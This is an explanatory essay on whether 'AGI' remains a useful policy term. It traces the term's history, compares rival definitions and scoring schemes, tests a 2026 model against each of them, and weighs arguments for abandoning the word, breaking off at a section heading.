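# Is "AGI" still a useful term for policy, and could separate AGI and ASI labels replace it?

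## Where the two terms came from and what policy asks of them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Both definitions are rough, and the exact meaning of AGI is disputed. Several AI companies have made AGI their stated goal, and the term has spread from research papers to contracts, bills and campaign material. Critics say it now means too many things to guide law or public debate. One proposal is to keep AGI for systems that exist or are close, and to use ASI for much stronger systems that may follow.

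Both terms are older than the AI systems people now argue about, and some of the current trouble with them comes from the purposes they were coined for.

### Narrow AI and the name for its opposite

Narrow AI is AI built for one kind of task. A spam filter, for example, only sorts mail. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists several narrow systems that outperform every human at their one task: AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its amino acid sequence better than any scientist, and Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer that could not have played cards, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

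In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of AI's best-known founders, expected machines that would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and hold their own in office politics. By the late 1990s many researchers had settled for single tasks such as games. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that "AGI" caught on among colleagues who disliked this narrowing and wanted to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided people into those working on the real problem and those wasting their time. She points out that much of the supposedly trivial work on games later helped the whole field advance. Mitchell and Bryson can both be right, because calling one research programme the serious one implies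 that the others are less serious.

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote in 1997 for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud's main worry was an arms race between states whose factories could copy themselves and run without people. Humans limit military production, Gubrud argued, because they tire, make mistakes and resist being marched into senseless wars, and advanced AGI would remove that limit. The paper accordingly defines advanced AGI as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and is usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The definition does not require consciousness, and its examples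 range from managing a mine to planning a battle.

Gubrud's definition suits policy rather well because it picks out the property that would change the strategic situation, that the machine can stand in for a person, and leaves the rest open. But it sets no upper limit. AI that rivals the brain and AI that surpasses it both qualify, so the original AGI already included what people now call superintelligence. Gubrud also doubted that there would be a separate human-level stage: "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability." A machine with human reasoning would also have instant access to databases and fast calculation, would never need rest, and could run in as many copies as the factories allowed. Gubrud added that real systems would probably develop through odd and unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence altogether.

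Hardly anyone picked up Gubrud's phrase. The version that spread came from a search for a book title, according to *Who coined the term "AGI"?* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better. Some years later, someone pointed out to him that Gubrud had used the phrase first.

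The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that its natural opposite, "weak AI", needlessly insulted the people who had built Deep Blue. They also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" in John Searle's sense, for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. They chose "AGI" partly to avoid a term with two meanings, though "AGI" later came to have more than one meaning too.

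Goertzel acknowledged weaknesses in the replacement term. No real intelligence is totally general, because every system is better at some problems than at others, and nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. The name was good enough for a book and for the research community that grew up around it, neither of which required anyone to decide whether a particular machine qualified.

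The early users also disagreed about what would qualify. The website Globaia lists two of their definitions. Pennachin and Goertzel described a program that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself, with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Peter Voss, another early advocate of AGI, required only a computer system that matches or exceeds the real-time cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated human. A machine could meet Voss's standard without having worries or feelings. The rival definitions in use today have added to this early disagreement.

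### Superintelligence and the short step

Superintelligence is the older of the two ideas. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He famously argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could build a better machine than any person could. Its successor could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

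Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses humans at everything, but a machine would only need to surpass them at designing machines to start the intelligence explosion he described. A system that was superhuman at AI research but mediocre at poetry or diplomacy could therefore start the explosion without being ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

Good also thought the distance between an ordinary mind and an ultraintelligent one was short. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that, if engineers could build one at all, doubling the cost would produce ultraintelligence. Good presented this as a guess, but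 it shows how little interest Good had in stopping at the human level.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, and he counted social skills and general wisdom among those fields as well as scientific creativity. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than one human brain in many fields, such as holding a conversation. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the word to a much wider public with a looser definition, an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in nearly every domain that matters. Good had compared the machine with any man however clever, Bostrom in 1998 with the best brains, and the book with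 humans in general. All three definitions use "far", "much" or "greatly" without giving a number.

In the 1998 paper, Bostrom argued that superintelligence would come soon after human-level AI. AIs would help to build better AIs. Faster chips alone would also help. If processor speed doubled in eighteen months, the same AI would think twice as fast, and a few more doublings would produce "weak superintelligence", a mind with human abilities that runs much faster than a human one. Developers could copy a learned skill directly from one system to another instead of training it again. Investment would also rise sharply once machines reached the human level. Bostrom also saw no natural stopping point at which opponents could plausibly tell developers to stop.

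These reasons to expect acceleration do not establish how long it would take, and Bostrom was later more guarded about this. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), a collection of short essays, he described one scenario in which the step takes weeks or hours, but allowed for a more gradual one in which several powers develop the technology side by side. Other writers also expected a short step but doubted that its starting point would be easy to see. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expected a messy run of small improvements that would progressively blur the line between narrow AI and AGI. Yet the next sentence describes machines "crossing the threshold of AGI" and setting off rapid self-improvement, as many experts believed they would. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because if the line is blurred, no one can say on which day a machine crossed it.

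If superintelligence arrives within weeks of AGI, one term is enough for most policy purposes, because no legislature could act in the interval. Separate labels are useful only if the interval is long or governments can make it long. Some policy writing already treats the two as stages with a decision between them. Jerome Glenn, in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations, describes a progression from narrow to general to super intelligence, and holds that the initial conditions set for AGI will determine whether ASI benefits humanity.

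### Ambiguity, vagueness and contested meaning

People who complain that AGI is "ill-defined" may have quite different complaints in mind, and the remedies differ too.

The term AGI is ambiguous because it has several distinct meanings. Pennachin and Goertzel imagined a self-directed program with feelings of its own, while Gubrud described a replacement for human labour. "Biweekly" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean twice a week or once every two weeks. If a contract promises biweekly pay, the parties can remove the ambiguity by picking one meaning and writing it down.

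A word is vague when it has one meaning but unclear borderline cases. Everyone knows what "tall" means, but no one can say at which centimetre it begins. A theme park that wants only tall riders on its roller coaster paints a line on a board. The line is arbitrary, but the attendant can apply it. AGI is vague because Bess improves in small steps, none of which obviously produces the first AGI. Superintelligence is also vague, because of those adverbs.

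A contested concept is harder to repair. Three siblings may all want a fair division of their late mother's house, but one means equal shares, another means more for whoever is poorest, and the third means more for whoever nursed her. They understand each other but disagree about what "fair" requires because they disagree about what matters, and neither a definition nor a measurement can settle that. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts "essentially contested" and found them above all in politics, art and morality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies the idea to AGI. It argues that calling something intelligent praises it as well as describing it, so more evidence about machines will not alone end the disagreement.

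Disputes among psychologists partly support this. Goertzel liked that "AGI" echoed the "g factor", the single general ability that IQ tests supposedly measure. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, told Scientific American that such tests are snapshots of current cultural values and environmental conditions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects general intelligence altogether, for machines and people alike, because she thinks abilities can conflict. In her example, young children learn fast and flexibly, and for the same reason are poor long-term planners. If she is right, anyone who ranks whole minds has to decide which abilities count for more, and that decision is partly a value judgement.

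Aguilera Briones leaves open whether intelligence meets all of Gallie's conditions. Even if it does, how we weigh different abilities matters only while a system is strong in some and weak in others. If a machine beat every human at everything, every way of weighing abilities would rank it above humans. So disagreement should be strongest over uneven systems around the human level, which is where most arguments about AGI take place.

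### Four jobs for a word in policy

How serious these faults are depends on what people use the term for. In policy, a term like AGI can indicate a general direction, name a target for forecasts, set the scope of a law, or trigger a duty.

The term AGI needs little precision when it is used only to describe where the technology is heading. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) writes that if current trends continue, AI will probably come to match people at a wide range of mental skills, a prospect he calls by its common name, AGI. A minister can learn from this warning what to expect and why security officials should care, without knowing exactly where AGI begins.

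Forecasts need a more precise term, because people who predict the date of an event must have the same event in mind. Aguilera Briones cites a survey of AI experts whose answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. The experts gave a median date of 2047 for when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but they gave the full automation of labour an even chance only by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Forecasters have since moved their estimates much closer to the present, but the gap is still a reason to quote any forecast for "AGI" with the question that produced it.

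When a word sets the scope of a law, someone has to decide which systems and companies the law covers. Mitchell points out in Scientific American that different definitions of AGI could change how a policy applies, and the computer scientist Pei Wang calls a regulation that fits all of them "simply impossible". Wang may be overstating the difficulty, since a statute needs only one definition and can supply its own. Laws also often use vague terms such as "reasonable care", but courts have had generations and thousands of ordinary cases to work out what that term means. A law about AGI would have only a handful of cases, each with a great deal of money at stake, and a developer would need to know whether the law applied before spending that money.

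A trigger is a condition that brings a duty, right or prohibition into force. Suppose a law orders a company to halt training and notify a regulator once it has built AGI. The law needs a date as well as a category, and someone with the authority to declare that the date has come. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrived. This ambiguity is harmless when the term only describes a general direction of progress, but it makes a trigger nearly unworkable, because the company and the regulator could disagree in good faith for a year, and the company would have every reason to prolong the disagreement. Aguilera Briones concludes more generally that no one can adjudicate a regulatory trigger or a contractual right before fixing the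 category it rests on, and adds that who fixes it is currently left to informal practice.

So a term can work well in a speech but be useless in a statute. For which of these four jobs, if any, is "AGI" still good enough? And would policymakers do those jobs better if they used "AGI" for the systems of today and the near future, and "ASI" for the much stronger ones that may come later?

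## Why one system can count as AGI and not count

The common definitions of AGI are short and sound alike. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains one, and its *Our vision for the future of AGI* contains another. Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives a third. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has collected several more, including wordings from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition and includes a scoring method.

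| Whose definition | AGI is ... |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" |
| OpenAI, website | "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" |
| Google DeepMind (Dragan and colleagues) | "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" |
| Demis Hassabis, as quoted by Toner | "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can" |
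| François Chollet, as quoted by Toner | "a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" |

Chollet's definition concerns how a system learns, while the others mostly concern what it can already do. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) summarises his objection to measuring performance, which is that a developer can achieve high performance with enough training data or narrow tuning. Similarly, a student who has memorised ten years of past exam papers may get the same mark as one who understands the subject, and only a new kind of question will show the difference. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, uses a stricter version of his definition in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, where an AGI must be able to "acquire any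 skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

Google DeepMind defines AGI as able to do "most" cognitive tasks, while its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, requires "all" cognitive capabilities. A system with one weakness could therefore meet the first definition and fail the second. The word "all" is also hard to interpret. It could mean basic faculties such as memory and planning, which most adults have, or everything that at least one human can do, a standard no single person would meet.

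The OpenAI charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the usual definition narrowed. It first covered any task a human could do, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most researchers limited it to tasks a person can do at a computer, and some later limited it further to the economically valuable ones. The charter doesn't limit work to computer tasks, so read literally it includes plumbing and nursing. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI governance at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The same machine could therefore meet the standard at one time and not at another. If AI makes translation almost free, translation is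 no longer valuable work, and doing it well counts for little toward AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues leave money out of their definition because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

None of the company definitions specifies which humans are the standard. Fletcher and Khan point out that the standard could be the best person at each task, a person picked at random or an average over everyone, and that some discussions compare the machine with humanity as a whole. Google DeepMind has also used a much higher standard than its short definition suggests. AI News reports that a paper from the company defined "Exceptional AGI", one category on its "Levels of AGI" scale, as performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. An AI could outperform the average adult years before it reached that level.

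Only the charter requires autonomy. Aguilera Briones considers it a defect that other definitions don't address autonomy, because someone who has to judge whether a system is AGI can't tell if success under close human prompting is enough. On this view, a definition that states autonomy is unnecessary would work just as well as one that requires it.

### A definition with a score

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to remove the guesswork by using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test results rise and fall together. The researchers took ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each a weight of 10%. A grader gives the AI tasks adapted from human tests and adds up the points, and a total of 100% means AGI. The paper specifies kinds of task and gives examples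 but doesn't fix a set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time and developers can't simply train on the answers.

| Ability | What the tests involve | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture, and what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing text | 6% | 10% |
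| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, inferring what others think | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information during a task | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4% | 4% |
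| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Simple tasks done fast, such as drawing circles with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

As of August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only these two models.

The total is less informative than the ten separate scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the points assumes that abilities can compensate for one another, so a high score in one area can hide a complete absence in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable. If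 memory storage carried half the total weight and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to about 32%. If graders used the geometric mean, multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root, GPT-5 would score zero because its memory storage score is zero.

The test also sets a higher bar than the definition. The definition refers to a well-educated adult, but according to the paper's limitations section, a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. Many well-educated adults would therefore fall short of AGI by this measure.

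### Uneven abilities

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Researchers call this profile jagged, meaning that AI systems are superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy. The weak spots shift as models improve. In early 2025, Science News reported that models could answer doctoral-level science questions correctly but still miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

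Toner explains that a system can meet some definitions of AGI but not others because AI capabilities are jagged. If AI had progressed smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, a system would have met all the definitions at roughly the same time, and their differences would hardly have mattered. Similarly, most children pass all the usual tests of adulthood within a few years, so it makes little difference which test a law uses. The choice would matter a great deal for someone who earned a doctorate at nine but still could not cross a road alone at forty. AI systems are closer to this person, because they soon meet definitions that reward their strengths but may take years to meet one that requires them to have no serious weakness.

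Aguilera Briones illustrates the effect with the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper sorts definitions into five families by what they measure and checks the claim against each, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim holds only under definitions that measure task performance. It fails under Chollet's approach, the psychological test battery and Google DeepMind's levels, and it cannot be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI is replacing workers. The sorting and scoring are one author's judgement, but a recent case shows much the same pattern with far stronger AI.

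### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can work directly in a computer's browser, spreadsheets and design software. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified for them, but added "I think we're there" (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Brockman singled out computer use, and thought AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once expected (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, also announced that AGI had arrived.

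These remarks do not settle which definition Brockman had in mind, and the answer depends on it.

**Learning new skills.** Brockman's best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must explore to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize tested them on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

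Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses features OpenAI offers its customers. A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses sessions that grow too long. The choice of harness made far more difference than how long the model thought. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup, well above its best result in the standard one.

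Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison, including in its own coverage. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with the 62.7% from the same harness, which is still a huge jump. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 0.5% for both of those models.

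OpenAI has a reasonable case for its own setup. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that the official harness understated Sol's ability. Unlike a person playing these games, a model limited to its own notes does not remember what it was thinking three moves ago. But the standard harness lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. The choice of setup depends on whether "AGI" describes a model or a model together with its software. The definitions in the table refer to an "AI" or a "system", which could mean either.

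In OpenAI's setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By that measure, it learned the games more efficiently than people did, but it cost much more per game. Human testers cost about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which at that rate would have paid for more than 1,400 human attempts, and it covered far fewer games than that.

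ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike most real problems, the games have fixed rules and definite goals. When the foundation launched the test, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to use the term. This fits the foundation's definition, which requires an AGI to be able to learn "any" skill. No finite set of games can prove that a system meets this requirement, although a single failure can prove that it does not. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* already listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%, and the foundation plans to replace each test that AI masters with a harder one.

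**Economically valuable work.** The standard most clearly unmet is the one in OpenAI's own charter, which requires AI to "outperform" humans at "most" economically valuable work. The most direct evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, October 2025), which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients have paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), OpenAI's rival Anthropic reported scores of about 21% for Astra and 41.3% for its own Claude Fable 5.2. Neither figure amounts to "most" work, even though the index is easier to meet than the charter's standard, because it accepts work that only equals a professional's and leaves out every job that cannot be done remotely.

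OpenAI's launch did little to fill this gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that the company left out one of its own benchmarks of economic work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does report strong results for computer use. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests everyday computer tasks and gives partial credit, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, another professional test, Astra scored 41.4%, more than twice Sol's result. A business might find either result very useful, but neither shows that Astra does most jobs better than the people who hold them.

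The answer may not stay "no" for long. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard, and the leading score has risen about sixteenfold in little more than a year. If a later model passes 50%, people will presumably start to argue about whether AGI must also be able to do physical work, such as plumbing.

**"Generally smarter than humans".** Astra does much better under OpenAI's other definition, because very few people are smarter than it at physics or number theory. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave it 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. It got 49 right, for under $3 each on average, and in several cases where graders first marked it wrong, the mistake was in the human solution. OpenAI also reports that Astra helped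 to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240.

The problem with this definition is the word "generally". Rebecca Johnson asked which humans it means, what they are less smart at, and with what tools. OpenAI's own table of results also includes scores on the Intelligence Index, in which the independent tester Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one number. Astra scored 61.2, Sol, the model it replaced, scored 60.9, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. An index is a crude measure of general ability, and Artificial Analysis replaced this version soon afterwards. But if being generally smart makes Astra an AGI, it is hard to see why the AGI era began with Astra rather than with Sol or Claude Fable 5.1.

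Google DeepMind's short definition, which requires matching humans at most cognitive tasks, is probably the easiest for Astra to meet, provided that "humans" means ordinary adults. The average adult cannot do research physics, write software or draft a legal contract, and Astra can do all of these to some standard. But no one has a complete list of cognitive tasks, so no one can check whether Astra can do most of them. If the comparison is with skilled professionals, Astra's results on the freelance projects count against it, since many of those projects are cognitive tasks too.

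The word "all" in Hassabis's definition changes the answer again. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities, and was confident that researchers could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is very likely right about the eight-year-old. But his objection applies to Hassabis's definition, and the company Brockman works for has published two others, neither of which contains the word "all". Walsh and Brockman could agree about everything Astra can and cannot do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

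**The ten abilities.** Astra has no published score on the psychological test, so any estimate is rough. It is clearly strong at mathematics, and its ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that on-the-spot reasoning has improved a great deal since GPT-5. Memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero, is harder to grade. OpenAI describes an experimental feature in its coding tool that lets Astra keep notes when a session exceeds the text it can handle at once, and search earlier parts of the session later. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide a missing ability. A grader who agreed might give Astra no points for memory storage, which would cap its total at 90%. A grader who only checked whether Astra could retell a story the next day might give it most of the points. Two graders could therefore reach different answers about the same system, even using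 the most exact definition available. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such disagreements and let readers judge whose estimate is reasonable.

Johnson does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition or measurement against which to judge it. Her premise is sound, but it only supports the weaker conclusion that neither Brockman nor his critics can show whether he is right.

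### The argument that AGI arrived before Astra

Some academics with no product to sell had reached Brockman's conclusion months earlier. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment article in Nature, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, answered yes. The university published Erika Johnson's account of their argument.

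Chen and colleagues begin by removing requirements that no person meets. Nobody is perfect even in their own field, and nobody can do every cognitive task, so neither can be necessary for general intelligence. People have false memories and biases, so a model's inventions do not disqualify it. Nor does the lack of a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. The remaining requirements are breadth across many domains and real competence within them. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which a judge has to tell human from machine by text alone. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving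 in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues argue that models had already reached the first two tiers, and that insisting on the third confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

This argument's strength is its consistency, since a standard that would exclude every human cannot be a standard for human-level intelligence. It is weaker on abilities that nearly every human has. Almost anyone can remember next week what they learned today, but the models of early 2026 mostly could not, at least without outside notes. Chen and colleagues can reply that a person with amnesia is still intelligent, which is true, but such a person would struggle to hold most jobs.

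In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of a reply they published in Nature, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI. They argue that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, and that success on benchmarks is poor evidence of this because developers can train for the test. They add that similar behaviour can come from quite different processes. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people succeeded even with new photographs, but nobody concluded that the birds could reason. In a study the paper cites, language models rated the reliability of news sources much as humans did, but when the evidence was thin, the humans tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts.

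Parts of this reply soon became outdated. It played down AI's results in mathematics as recombinations of known techniques, applied to isolated and sometimes obscure problems. According to OpenAI, by July 2026 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem that had been open for decades. ARC-AGI-3 tests the kind of adaptation to new situations that the reply calls for, and models have since mastered it. The historical charge is also weaker than it looks, because Gubrud's 1997 definition depended largely on whether a machine could do work that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Marcus himself co-wrote the ten-ability definition, which is a set of tasks, although it includes a warning that graders should rephrase questions in case a developer has trained on them.

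The point about processes survives, because no test score bears on it directly. Chen and colleagues think what a system can do is what matters, while their critics think how it does it matters too. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the Nature article, describes human-level intelligence as a grab bag of related abilities, so a system can have it in one sense and not in another. For policy about dangerous abilities, Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument, since a system that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whatever goes on inside it. Their critics' argument is stronger when people must rely on a system in situations that nobody has tested. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether a model will admit uncertainty about an unusual patient learns little from the model's exam results.

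## The argument that AGI no longer helps policy, and the case for keeping it

Brockman, Walsh and Chen can each be right about today's AI by their own definition of AGI. In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner argues that this is a good reason to stop using the word, even though it "had a good run".

She compares the concept to a cloud. From far away it looks like a single spot, but anyone who gets close finds a spread of related ideas with no centre. Set out in steps, her argument runs as follows:

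1. A fuzzy term is useful as long as it points listeners in roughly the direction the speaker intends. AGI did this while every version of it was far beyond the AI that existed.
2. The best current systems are inside the cloud. They have passed some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'.
3. So people who use the word now mean different things by it, and often do not notice.
4. These misunderstandings make it harder to plan together for much more advanced AI.

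Toner grants that many useful concepts are fuzzy, including justice and freedom. She objects to "AGI" because its meaning is fuzzy at the level of capability that AI has now reached.

The first premise fits the early history of the term. Early users disagreed about whether an AGI needed feelings, but this hardly mattered when they were contrasting it with a spam filter, which none of their definitions covered. But even when AGI is distant, a vague term is only safe for describing a general direction. The surveyed experts thought that automating every task and automating all labour were both decades away, yet they gave very different dates depending on the wording. AGI was therefore already a poor target for forecasts when Toner thinks it was a useful word.

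The second premise is now hard to deny. Toner dates the change to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a way that earlier AI was not. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after she wrote, is a better example than any she had, because how close it comes to AGI depends so much on the definition.

This premise leaves open how long the situation will last. If AI keeps improving, systems will eventually meet even the most demanding performance-based definitions of AGI, and then everyone who defines AGI by performance will agree that it exists. People who require consciousness may never agree, but few policies depend on their agreement. The confusion may therefore be temporary, but governments have to make many of their decisions about AI while it lasts.

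The third premise needs more support than Toner gives it, because people can mean different things by "AGI" without misunderstanding each other. She imagines three people who use the term: one means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with access to tools; another means AI that could run civilisation without humans; and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. If these three talked to each other, they would probably notice the difference quickly. The risk of misunderstanding is greater when nobody asks what the others mean, or when the meaning changes as people talk.

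*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) traces how the meaning of AGI shifted during an interview between the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. The term first meant a system that does basically anything a person can do at a computer, only better. It then meant "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", then systems that can do almost any cognitive task, and finally systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio remarks that the last definition would include calculators and automated telephone switchboards. Klein and Buchanan may have understood each other, but a listener who learned that AGI was coming could not tell whether to expect better software or the end of most office work.

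The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a forum on AI and national security in the US Capitol. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports that the participants agreed on the risks, without tying them to a single milestone, even though the meaning of AGI is in dispute. So people can plan together without settling what AGI means. But the participants did this by discussing the risks directly, which is roughly what Toner recommends.

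### Wargames in which the definition mattered

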